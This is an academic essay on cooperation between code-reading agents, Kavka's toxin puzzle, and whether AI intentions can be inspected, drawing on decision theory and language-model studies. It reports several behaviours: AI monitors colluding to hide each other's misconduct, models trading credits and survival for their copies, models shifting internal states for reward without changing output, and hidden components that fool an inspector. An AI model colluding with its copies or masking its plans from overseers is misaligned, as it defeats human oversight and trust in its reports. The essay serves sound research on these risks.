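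In the main example, each player chooses a threshold θ, and the player's agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. The observed difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. The first agent cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, and the second if its error is at most 1/2, so they cooperate 25% and 50% of the time.

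If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate and each player gets 3. To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose one player lowers the threshold by a small amount *d*.

1. The true difference is now *d*, so the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − *d*.
2. The player's own agent cooperates only if *d* plus its error is at most 1 − *d*, which has probability 1 − 2*d*.
3. In this game, an agent earns 3 if its opponent cooperates and another 1 if it defects itself. The player's average payoff is therefore 3(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 3 − *d*.

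With *d* = 0.1, the player gets 2.9. Larger reductions don't help, and raising the threshold above 1 only makes the opponent cooperate less. The opponent, whose threshold is still 1, gets 2.5. Both lose a little from the mismatch, whereas two slightly different CliqueBots would each fall from 3 to 1.

The random error is essential here. Without it, a player could choose a threshold of 0.4 against an opponent with a threshold of 1. The difference of 0.6 would be below the opponent's threshold but above the player's own, so the opponent would cooperate while the player's agent defected, and the player would get 4. The error prevents this because even a small difference makes the opponent defect some of the time. Other kinds of error can limit cooperation. If mutual cooperation gives each player only 2, a successful defector gets 3 and the error follows a bell curve, Oesterheld, Treutlein and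 colleagues' results imply that agents in equilibrium cooperate at most half the time, even with exact copies.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain the same payoffs as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. The measure can simply be 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. This is CliqueBot's rule again, so we learn little from the result about agents that are merely similar. More natural measures restrict the outcomes. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff under some conditions.

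They also trained simple neural networks to play such games. Networks that started from random weights and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents, the networks reached partial cooperation.

Whether such a game is fair depends on how it measures similarity. The thresholds in the main example describe what the agents do, so two agents with the same threshold get the same payoff even if their code differs. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also suggest that agents might judge similarity by whether they share a code base. An agent that makes the same decisions but comes from a different code base would then look less similar and get less cooperation.

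Cooperation between similar agents isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work may cooperate by covering up each other's misconduct. They model agents that have only partial information about their opponents, for instance that both belong to the same model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, agents that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. A developer who wants one copy of a model to report another may therefore prefer that the copies not recognise each other.

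### Telling models that a counterpart shares their weights

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tests whether GPT 5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 treat their copies differently from other models. In its simulated environment, models earn credits by completing tasks. Each model pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep, and the platform shuts it down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The tested model chooses between two packages, each specifying the tasks or credits that it and another model will receive.

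Perrault and Wilder varied how they described the other model. Some prompts described a "continuation" or a "fork" of the tested model, with the same weights and context (the text available to the model). Others described an instance with the same weights but a different history, or a model with different weights. Three more versions each gave the model with different weights one added trait: similar goals, similar capabilities, or a habit of spending its spare credits on video games.

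The models faced four kinds of choice. In the first, the tested model could take credits for itself or let the other model have 40. In the second, it had 9 credits and could either earn the 1 more it needed to survive the round or let the other model have 10,000. In the third, it could gain 100 credits by letting the other model shut down. The fourth was about which model got which tasks, since the models consistently preferred some tasks to others.

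GPT 5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with different weights but similar goals as highly as credits for itself. It valued credits less for recipients described in other ways, including an instance with the same weights but a different history. Shared weights were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment.

Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two descriptions differed only in the words "continuation" and "fork". Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol cares about the other model for its own sake, and cares more if the prompt makes that model seem closer. A simpler reading is that Sol responds to the ordinary associations of the two words. On either reading, Sol distinguishes between two cases that a test comparing weights or context would treat alike.

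GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every counterpart, whatever the counterpart's weights, and usually gave up its own survival to keep the other model running. The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down.

These choices don't test CliqueBot's strategy directly. CliqueBot cooperates because an identical program will cooperate in return, but in the basic version of the experiment the other model never receives the question, so it can't reciprocate. Perrault and Wilder came closer to testing the strategy in a version where the prompt described repeated training runs and a reward based on each model's average credits. In that version, if each copy gives up 20 credits whenever this lets another copy have 40, and each gives as often as it receives, they all earn more on average.

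Sol and GLM instead became less generous and mostly maximised their own immediate credits. Only Fable began to value credits for a continuation or fork of itself above credits for other models. It also became more willing to let its copies shut down in exchange for credits, which makes sense if it was maximising their combined total.

Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can alter the results dramatically, and that models may recognise the environment as a test. This possibility came up in 19% of GLM's basic responses, 4% of Fable's and almost none of Sol's. The models also could not check the prompt's claim that the other model shared their weights. An agent that gives credits to anyone described as its continuation is much easier to exploit than CliqueBot, because an impostor needs only the right description.

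## The toxin puzzle when intentions can be read directly

An inspector can also pay an agent for having a single internal state, regardless of the rest of its code. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes such an arrangement in a thought experiment where a brain scanner detects intentions.

### Kavka's puzzle

A billionaire offers to pay a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A scanner will check her intention at midnight, and she has no doubt that it works. If she passes, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m., hours before the time for drinking. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind.

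Kavka puts no price on the illness. If it is as bad as losing $1,000, the four combinations are worth:

| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to drink | −$1,000 | $0 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with $1,000 subtracted from each. Drinking corresponds to taking one box, and intending to drink corresponds to being predicted to take one box. The best result is to intend to drink and then not drink, which the contract allows.

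But the woman can't win the money by planning to change her mind. If she expects at midnight to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend. She might resolve to go through with it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But she can work out before midnight that by the afternoon the money will already be in her account or it won't, and drinking will only make her ill.

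The contract also bars her from agreeing to forfeit her savings if she doesn't drink, hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the important facts. She looks for evidence, like that in Newcomb's problem, that people who drink are the ones who get paid, but there is none because she is the first person to receive the offer. In another version, past winners drank less often than past losers.

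Kavka concludes that an intention is not an inner performance or a command to oneself, since she could easily produce one of those at midnight. He thinks it is better viewed as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. His argument then runs:

1. An intention to drink has to be based on reasons to drink.
2. Tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
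3. She knows this at midnight.
4. She therefore can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty.

The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. Kavka compares this to belief. Someone offered money to believe that it is raining can't simply do so while looking at a clear sky. Our reasons for action limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe.

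### Whether a rational agent would drink

The second step is the most disputed. David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), holds that a rational agent judges a plan as a whole, even when the time comes to carry out the unpleasant part. She compares how she will fare if she carries it out with how she would have fared if she had never adopted it. Here she compares $999,000 with nothing, so she should drink. If she knows at midnight that drinking will be rational, she can intend to do it. By the same test, an agent whose threat has failed should not carry it out if that would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

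Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention treats people as planners, reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees that sticking to a plan despite a temporary temptation is often rational. A person who has decided to stop after one glass of wine may want a second, but would regret it the next day. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret afterwards. Bratman therefore thinks that a rational agent would not drink it, and that an agent who foresees this can't reason her way to an intention to drink it.

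Gauthier and Bratman disagree about which alternatives still matter in the afternoon. Gauthier compares drinking with never having made the plan, which is no longer possible. Bratman gives more weight to what the agent can still control, and by then she can control only whether she becomes ill.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a rule that would also have her drink, but doesn't require her to have made a plan. A *comprehensive strategy* specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. The rule evaluates each strategy S by

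Σ (initial probability of outcome *w* under S) × (initial value of *w*),

and tells the agent to do whatever the best strategy specifies. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. With a reliable scanner, a strategy that includes drinking is worth $999,000 and one that doesn't is worth nothing, so she drinks.

Meacham is replying to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argue that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this is no fault of the agents' decision theory. The same defence could apply to the toxin puzzle, since the contract bans binding arrangements. Meacham objects that a problem where the agent can bind herself is a different problem, so doing well there doesn't excuse a bad result in the original, especially when agents following other rules avoid it.

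But Meacham's rule has odd results too. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go even if she expects to drink. This is because the rule evaluates strategies as if she will follow them. Like the toxin puzzle, this case depends on whether she can count on her future self.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a similar case in which the person who reads the agent's intention has an ordinary reason to care about the later act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

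Once in the city, a causal agent sees nothing to gain from paying. An evidential agent also refuses, because it is already safe and paying would only mean that it is $1,000 poorer. If these agents know themselves well enough to foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay. Suppose each agent says that it will pay, and the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often. The expected losses are:

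- An agent that will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- An agent that won't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

A functional agent pays and usually gets its ride. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees the million before deciding whether to leave the $1,000. They find it odd that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest that the reason may be moral, since refusing to pay betrays somebody who saved your life. Nobody suffers if the agent in the toxin puzzle doesn't drink, so the puzzle is a cleaner test of whether the earlier benefit alone can justify drinking.

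They offer several arguments for leaving the $1,000, which also support drinking the toxin. One is that causal and evidential agents would both commit in advance if they could, and that if making a commitment is rational, so is acting as though one had made it. Kavka's puzzle casts doubt on this inference, because the reasons for committing to an act are not reasons for doing it.

Another argument against evidential decision theory is that its agents would avoid information, although a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold so that it couldn't see whether the box was full. In the toxin puzzle, the same agent would prefer not to check its bank balance before the afternoon, when it decides whether to drink. If it hasn't checked, and it knows that the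 scanner is reliable and that people rarely abandon such intentions, it drinks because drinking is good evidence that it has been paid. Once it has seen the balance, it already knows whether it was paid, so it no longer has this reason to drink.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the observation that agents who leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Two-boxers accept this and still deny that leaving the money is rational. Bratman could likewise accept that agents who drink the toxin end up richer and still deny that drinking it is rational.

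### Reading intentions and predicting acts

The driver's lie detector tests whether the hitchhiker is sincere, whereas Newcomb's predictor predicts what the agent will do. A sincere agent may be wrong about itself. A hitchhiker who honestly expects to pay, but always finds an excuse at the cash machine, passes the test and keeps the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out this case by assuming that the agents know what they would do on arrival.

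Even when an agent knows itself perfectly, its intention can differ from what it does. Suppose the woman intends to drink the toxin, but the vial will break in the morning. Kavka's billionaire pays her, while a predictor who pays only if he correctly predicts that she will drink does not. If she doesn't intend to drink the toxin but will swallow it because she mistakes it for water, only the predictor pays. When the vial breaks, her intention still matches her policy, since she would have drunk from an intact one.

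With a program, the inspector can replace the scanner by reading some internal state *m* at midnight. Let *m* be 1 if the state is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *d* be 1 if the program later drinks and 0 if it doesn't. The program's payoff is

U = $1,000,000 × *m* − $1,000 × *d*.

"Drinking" can stand for any later act that costs the program $1,000. What the program should do depends on how *m* is connected to *d*.

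**The state always matches the act.** The inspector might simulate the following afternoon with a copy of the program, show it that the money has arrived, and set *m* to 1 if the copy drinks. Programs that drink once they are paid then get $999,000, and programs that never drink get nothing. Any two programs with the same policy get the same payoff, so the problem is fair. It has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who predicts perfectly, and a designer should build a program that drinks. A program can no longer get the best outcome in Kavka's puzzle, which is to intend to drink, be paid, and then not drink.

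**The program can set the state freely.** Suppose *m* is a line in the program's memory file that reads "plan: drink the toxin", and no other part of the program reads it. The best program writes the line, collects the million and doesn't drink. A program that neither writes the line nor drinks gets nothing.

Whether this problem is fair depends on whether writing to memory counts as behaviour. If it is instead part of a program's makeup, the two programs have the same policy but their payoffs differ by $1,000,000, so the problem fails the formal test. If writing the line counts as an output, their policies differ and the problem passes, but it becomes trivial because the inspector is paying for a written sentence. A program whose developer fixed the file in advance can't choose whether to write the line, so it can lose the million whatever it decides.

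**The state matches the act only some of the time.** Let *a* be the chance that the inspector finds *m* in a program that will drink if she pays it, and *b* the chance that she finds it in a program that won't. The expected payoffs are:

- A program that drinks if paid: *a* × $999,000
- A program that doesn't drink: *b* × $1,000,000

Drinking is the better policy whenever *b* is less than 0.999 × *a*. If the inspector finds *m* in 90% of drinkers, drinking is better as long as she finds it in fewer than 89.91% of the others. Drinking can be better even when she reads intentions very poorly, because getting the money matters a thousand times as much as avoiding the illness.

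Lie detectors for humans easily meet this condition. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the puzzle with an imperfect detector and cites estimates that current methods correctly classify about 70% to 80% of both true and false statements. At 75% for both, a woman who says she intends to drink and does so if paid would expect $749,250, while one who lies about it would expect $250,000. Wapner nevertheless considers such a model useless for a rational player, because acting on it would be irrational. Kavka's difficulty remains, since the calculation shows which kind of person does best but gives her no reason to drink after she has been paid.

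A designer doesn't have that difficulty, but *b* may differ between programs. The problem is then unfair, as it is with the blackmailer who misreads some programs more often than others, and the best policy can depend on the program. A program built to display *m* might be paid almost every time, so it should not drink.

A functional agent drinks if the inspector's reading depends on a model of its decision. If instead an accident of training produces both *m* and a habit of drinking, the agent does not drink, for the same reason that it smokes in the lesion problem.

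### Whether a freely set state is an intention

On Kavka's account, the line in the memory file is not an intention, because it has no effect on what the program is disposed to do. Writing it is like gritting one's teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin", which Kavka says the woman might try in a panic. An inspector who pays for the line is making a different offer from the billionaire, who pays for the intention itself.

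However, a settable state can do much more than this line does. Suppose the program's planner reads the file, cancels the afternoon's appointments, and will carry out the plan unless something changes it. The line would then have most of the effects that an intention has in a person. The program would also have settled its later behaviour by writing the line, so there may be no clear difference between its forming an intention and its binding itself. Kavka's contract could separate the two because a person's binding arrangements are mostly outside her head.

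This program would drink and end up with $999,000. To get the full million, its designer could add a separate component that deletes the plan at 10 a.m. The planner has no information about this component and sincerely plans to drink. Whether the program intends at midnight to drink then depends on whether we ask about the planner or the whole program. An inspector who read only the planner's state would pay, but one who read all of the code would see that the program as a whole is disposed not to drink.

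Hiding the deletion from the planner resembles the forgetting that Kavka's contract forbids. A program could also write a false belief into its own memory, such as that the bank will take the money back unless it drinks. It would then have an ordinary reason to drink, and could intend to do so. Kavka mentions this possibility when he says that rational action, rational intention and the agent's correct belief that it needn't drink can't all hold. The puzzle is therefore hardest for an agent that has accurate beliefs and a single decision process, and can't edit either. An AI system may lack any of these features.

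### Whether language models hold plans that others can read

If a language model has anything like intentions, they must be in its text or its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it works. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models can report and control some of their internal states. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the models. The company announced the results in October 2025 under the title *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

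The experiments rely on *concept vectors*. To get one for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. The result is a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. Adding it to the activations during another task injects the concept, and comparing it with the activations shows how strongly the model represents the concept at that point.

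One experiment tested something like a prior intention. The model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind, but the experimenter filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the answer appeared. This time the model accepted the answer as intentional more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

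Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and injected an unrelated concept as a control to check that the effect didn't come from injection alone. Injecting the right concept only *after* the answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use an earlier state when it judges whether it meant to say something. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but many other models showed it to some degree.

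This is evidence that the model holds a short-lived, readable state that it treats as its own intention. However, the state concerns only the next word, whereas the toxin puzzle involves a plan for tomorrow afternoon. The experiment also shows that an outsider can plant the state, after which the model sincerely reports an intention that played no part in producing its answer. Asking a model what it intended is therefore a poor substitute for checking what produced the answer.

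The driver in the hitchhiker problem also relies on agents knowing what they would do. In a review of earlier work, Lindsey describes tests by Laine and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, could predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts somewhat well. When two decision rules fit a situation equally well, the models predicted which one they would use only marginally better than chance. A sincere promise from one of these models could therefore be weak evidence of what it would do.

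### Whether models can change their states for a reward

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the billionaire's offer. Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in a second condition told it *not* to think about the word. Lindsey measured how closely the model's activations matched the word's concept vector as it wrote.

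When the prompt told a model to think about the word, every model represented it more strongly than a set of unrelated control words. Every model represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it, but most still represented it more strongly than the control words, much as people still think of an elephant when told not to. The results varied a lot across sentences and words.

Lindsey then replaced the instruction with an incentive. In one condition, Lindsey told the model that it would be rewarded if it thought about the word while writing, and in the other that it would be punished if it did. For Claude Opus 4.1, the results were very similar to those for direct instructions. In other versions, the stated consequence was that the user would be happy or sad, or that money would go to charity or to terrorist organisations.

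The models responded to what the prompt rewarded them for, and not only to encouraging words. Lindsey checked whether any positive phrase near a word strengthens its representation, using prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In the most informative control, the model would be rewarded or punished if the *user* thought about the word. The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent, even though the prompt still mentioned the word and the reward.

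In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation of the word fell back to the level of the control words by the network's last layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above that level at the last layer. An inspector who paid for *m* = "thinking about aquariums" would therefore be paying for a state that Opus 4.1 can strengthen on request without changing what it writes. This resembles the memory line that no other part of the program reads, although the model's control is far weaker. Lindsey calls the mechanism "highly imperfect".

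Thinking about a word is different from intending to act, and none of these experiments asked the model to represent a future act that it could then skip. A closer test would offer a model a reward for showing the internal signs of a plan to do a tedious task, give the reward as soon as the signs appeared, and then check whether the model did the task. If the model often showed the signs but skipped the task, the signs would be a poor basis for giving the reward. If the signs appeared only when the model went on to do the task, the arrangement would be close to Parfit's hitchhiker.

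The experiment has other limits. Lindsey used only a few prompt templates, and a concept vector may represent something besides the intended word. The prompt also has to name the word, and Lindsey suspects the model reuses machinery it developed for talking about a topic on request. An earlier paper, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), has a similar problem. Its models learned from labelled examples to shift their activations in a chosen direction, but Lindsey notes that the prompts also called for text with a related meaning. The shift could have been a by-product of preparing to write that text. Lindsey tried to reduce this problem by telling the model to write only the given sentence.

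### How well models notice their own states

Controlling a state and knowing about it are separate abilities. In Lindsey's best-known experiment, the model is told that a researcher may have injected a "thought" and asked whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before or while naming the concept, since otherwise it could infer the answer from its own words. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

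The model might report injections only because they make it more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also claim to detect an injection as a way to mention the concept. When Lindsey let it talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

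Researchers have since found similar abilities in models whose weights are public. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report modest detection rates and no false positives across several versions of the prompt. The ability is absent in models trained only to predict text, and appears when developers train them further on preferred and rejected answers. Lindsey helped supervise this work, so it is not a fully independent check.

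Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also replicated the detection result in large open models but interpreted it more narrowly. Their models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 was best at identifying abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The difference may come from the models tested, and both results are compatible with a mechanism that mainly detects anomalies.

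If that is how it works, a model might detect that an inspector had tampered with its plans without being able to identify the new plan. Its reports of its own intentions would also be unreliable in Kavka's puzzle, where the million depends on intending at midnight to drink the toxin, not merely on having something unusual in mind.

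## When being readable helps an agent and when it harms it

Being readable can help or harm an agent, depending on what the reader can do with the information. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker only picks up agents she can tell will pay, so an honest agent in the desert wants her to read it well. In poker, an agent wants its opponents to read it poorly.

### Commitment and partly readable agents

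The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen. A program's code already settles what the program will do, so when another player can read the code, it serves as a commitment that player can see.

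People reveal their plans less reliably than this. Gauthier, who thinks a rational agent would drink the toxin, called such agents *translucent* in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and asked when it pays them to be cooperative. Suppose a fraction *r* of agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with anyone they take to be cooperative, and the rest always defect. Let *p* be the chance that two cooperative agents recognise each other (if not, both defect), and *q* the chance that a cooperative agent mistakes a defector for a cooperative one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are:

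- Cooperative agent: *r*(1 + 2*p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)
- Defector: *r*(1 + 4*q*) + (1 − *r*)

The cooperative agent does better if *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*), where *p* is the probability of recognition, *q* is the probability of deception, and *r* is the fraction of the population that is cooperative. Recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as deception if half the population is cooperative, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is. Better reading raises *p* and lowers *q*, which helps cooperative agents and hurts defectors.

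Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass later studied games between translucent players, where a player who departs from a plan has some chance of being seen. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes this as free but unreliable simulation, and studies reliable simulation that isn't free for the reader.

### A trust game with inspection

In a small version of their main example, an investor decides whether to hand money to a recipient, whose program then shares the proceeds or keeps them. The investor's payoff is listed first.

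| | Recipient shares | Recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Don't invest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without inspection, the recipient would keep the money, so the investor doesn't invest and both get 1. Now suppose she can pay *c* to find out what the program will do. If *c* is below one half, there is an equilibrium where the recipient submits a sharing program with probability 1 − *c* and the investor inspects half the time:

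1. If the recipient shares with probability *s*, an investor who trusts blindly expects 2*s*.
2. If she inspects, she invests only when the program will share, and expects 2*s* + (1 − *s*) − *c* = 1 + *s* − *c*.
3. These are equal when *s* = 1 − *c*, and she then earns 2(1 − *c*) either way. This is more than 1 as long as *c* is below one half.
4. A sharing program earns 2 whether or not she inspects. A program that keeps the money earns 3 if she trusts blindly and 1 if she inspects, which also averages 2 if she inspects half the time.

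With *c* = 0.1, the recipient shares 90% of the time and the investor earns 1.8. A lower inspection cost makes the recipient share more often but doesn't lead to more inspections, because the investor has to inspect exactly half the time to keep the recipient indifferent. The recipient earns 2 at any cost below one half. Its designer therefore has a reason to bring the cost below one half but not to lower it further, even though the investor would benefit.

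The equilibrium without investment also survives. If the investor expects the recipient to keep the money, paying to confirm this only costs her *c*.

In an example with larger stakes from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system, which would earn $50,000 for her and the company to split, but the company might have told it to steal everything. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to test the system in a sandbox. In the cooperative equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice runs the test five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

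They prove a more general result for games in which the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated player, meaning that both players would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if that player could visibly commit to an action first. If simulation takes few enough resources, and barring certain ties in the payoffs, these games have an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. The result assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the program can't detect when it is being simulated, or at least can't react. It also assumes that the owner runs the same program that the reader inspected, which attestation could help establish.

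The trust game can fail the formal test of fairness even though the investor cares only about behaviour. Suppose two recipients' programs always share, so they have the same policy, but inspecting the first lowers the investor's payoff by 0.1 and inspecting the second lowers it by 0.6. In the cooperative equilibrium, the investor always invests in the first program, sometimes after inspecting it. The investor never invests in the second, because inspecting it lowers the payoff too much to support any investment. The first program earns 2 and the second earns 1, only because the first is easier to read.

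### Randomness the reader can't see

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins $1 from the other if the sides match and loses $1 if they don't. If neither can predict the other, both should choose at random, and both average $0. But if the matching player can run her opponent's program in advance, she matches it every time, and her opponent's average payoff falls from $0 to −$1.

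Kovařík and colleagues (2023) show that in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the simulated player can never gain from being simulated, whatever the simulation costs. The simulating player has no use for trust in such a game, so anything she learns can only help her win.

A program can protect itself with randomness that the reader can't see. If it computes its choices from a starting number stored in its file, she can reproduce them all, and it loses a dollar per game. If it uses a physical source of noise that she can't access, she learns only that it shows heads half the time, and it breaks even on average. The two programs look equally random to anyone who hasn't seen the stored number.

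Hidden randomness has a cost in the trust game. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study readers who learn only the probabilities a program uses. Applied to the small trust game, their argument runs:

1. The investor learns the probability *s* that the program will share. Investing is worth 2*s* to her and staying out is worth 1, so she is willing to invest if *s* is at least one half.
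2. The recipient earns 3 − *s* whenever she invests. It therefore has no reason to submit a program that shares more than half the time.
3. Against a program that shares half the time, an investor who inspects ends up with 1 − *c*. She would have done better to stay out, so she doesn't inspect.
4. If she never inspects, the recipient may as well keep everything, so she doesn't invest.

The recipient would be better off if it couldn't hide its randomness. The 2024 paper proves that this kind of inspection can't help in any game where the simulated program sees the reader's move before it acts.

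Being readable can help a program if the reader can trust it partially. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, Alice decides how much to trust Bob's robot, which can't tell full trust from partial trust. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

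Bob is again tempted to submit a robot that sometimes defects. But if it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust, and his expected payoff drops from about $29,000 to $12,000. He therefore has a reason to stop at 88%, where full trust is still worth about $5,900 to her. If simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits the robot that cooperates 88% of the time with probability 92%, and otherwise submits one that always defects. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

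### Threats and bad bargains

In Yudkowsky and Soares' blackmail problem, the blackmailer perfectly predicts whether a victim would pay, and she writes only to those who would. Each of them pays her $1,000. If a victim refused, she and the victim would each lose $1,000,000.

Suppose instead that she can't read her victims at all. Then sending the letter is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9% sure the victim will pay. A victim who would pay is usually safe as long as nobody can find this out, but being readable costs it $1,000.

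The result is different if publication costs the blackmailer only $100. She then profits from sending letters to strangers whenever more than about 9% of them pay. A victim who would refuse, but can't show it, may get a letter and lose $1,000,000. If the blackmailer can read this victim, she sees that a letter would only lose her $100 and doesn't send one. Being readable therefore protects agents that refuse threats and exposes agents that give in. However, a readable refusal doesn't protect the victim if the blackmailer has already committed to sending everyone a letter, whatever she reads.

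Readers can also exploit an agent without threatening it. Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* describes two agents that know each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points and mutual defection gives each 2. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Over four rounds, mutual cooperation gives each agent 12 points and mutual defection gives each 8. A reader might offer to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the other agent always cooperates, which would give the reader 14 and the other agent 9. An agent that compares this offer only with mutual defection accepts, because 9 is more than 8, so a reader who sees this in its code will offer it 9 instead of 12.

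A bargainer who can't see the agent's limit has to be more careful. If she gets only one offer, and refusal leads to mutual defection, demanding 14 is better than proposing 12 each only if the agent accepts the demand more than two thirds of the time. Secrecy helps an agent that would accept 9, but an agent that insists on 12 can safely show its code.

But two agents that honestly disagree about what is fair might both refuse and end up with 8 each. Yudkowsky's remedy is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other agent also gets less than its fair share. If the agent thinks 12 each is fair and the reader wants 11 for the agent and 13 for herself, the agent should refuse her offer but could accept 10 for itself and 11 for her. The reader then gets less than the 12 the agent considers fair, so she doesn't profit from claiming a different standard.

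A reply to the post proposes giving each agent what the *other* considers its fair share, which here means 11 for the agent and 12 for the reader. Both do better than with 10 and 11, and neither can raise its own payoff by changing its standard. Another commenter objects that an agent then loses nothing by setting a standard that hurts the other, so even a slightly spiteful agent would do so. Both proposals also need a standard of fairness to start from, which Yudkowsky explicitly assumes rather than provides.

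### One-sided and mutual reading

One-sided reading can build trust in the trust game because only the recipient can betray anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either player can betray the other, and a reader who only wants to maximise her own payoff defects whatever she learns about the other program. She therefore has no reason to pay for the information, and both players still get a payoff of 1.

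Agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate where they otherwise wouldn't. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both support climate work, each gets 40,000. If only one supports climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If AI systems run both funds, and their donors insist on open-source code, each system can make its climate donation depend on what the other's code will do.

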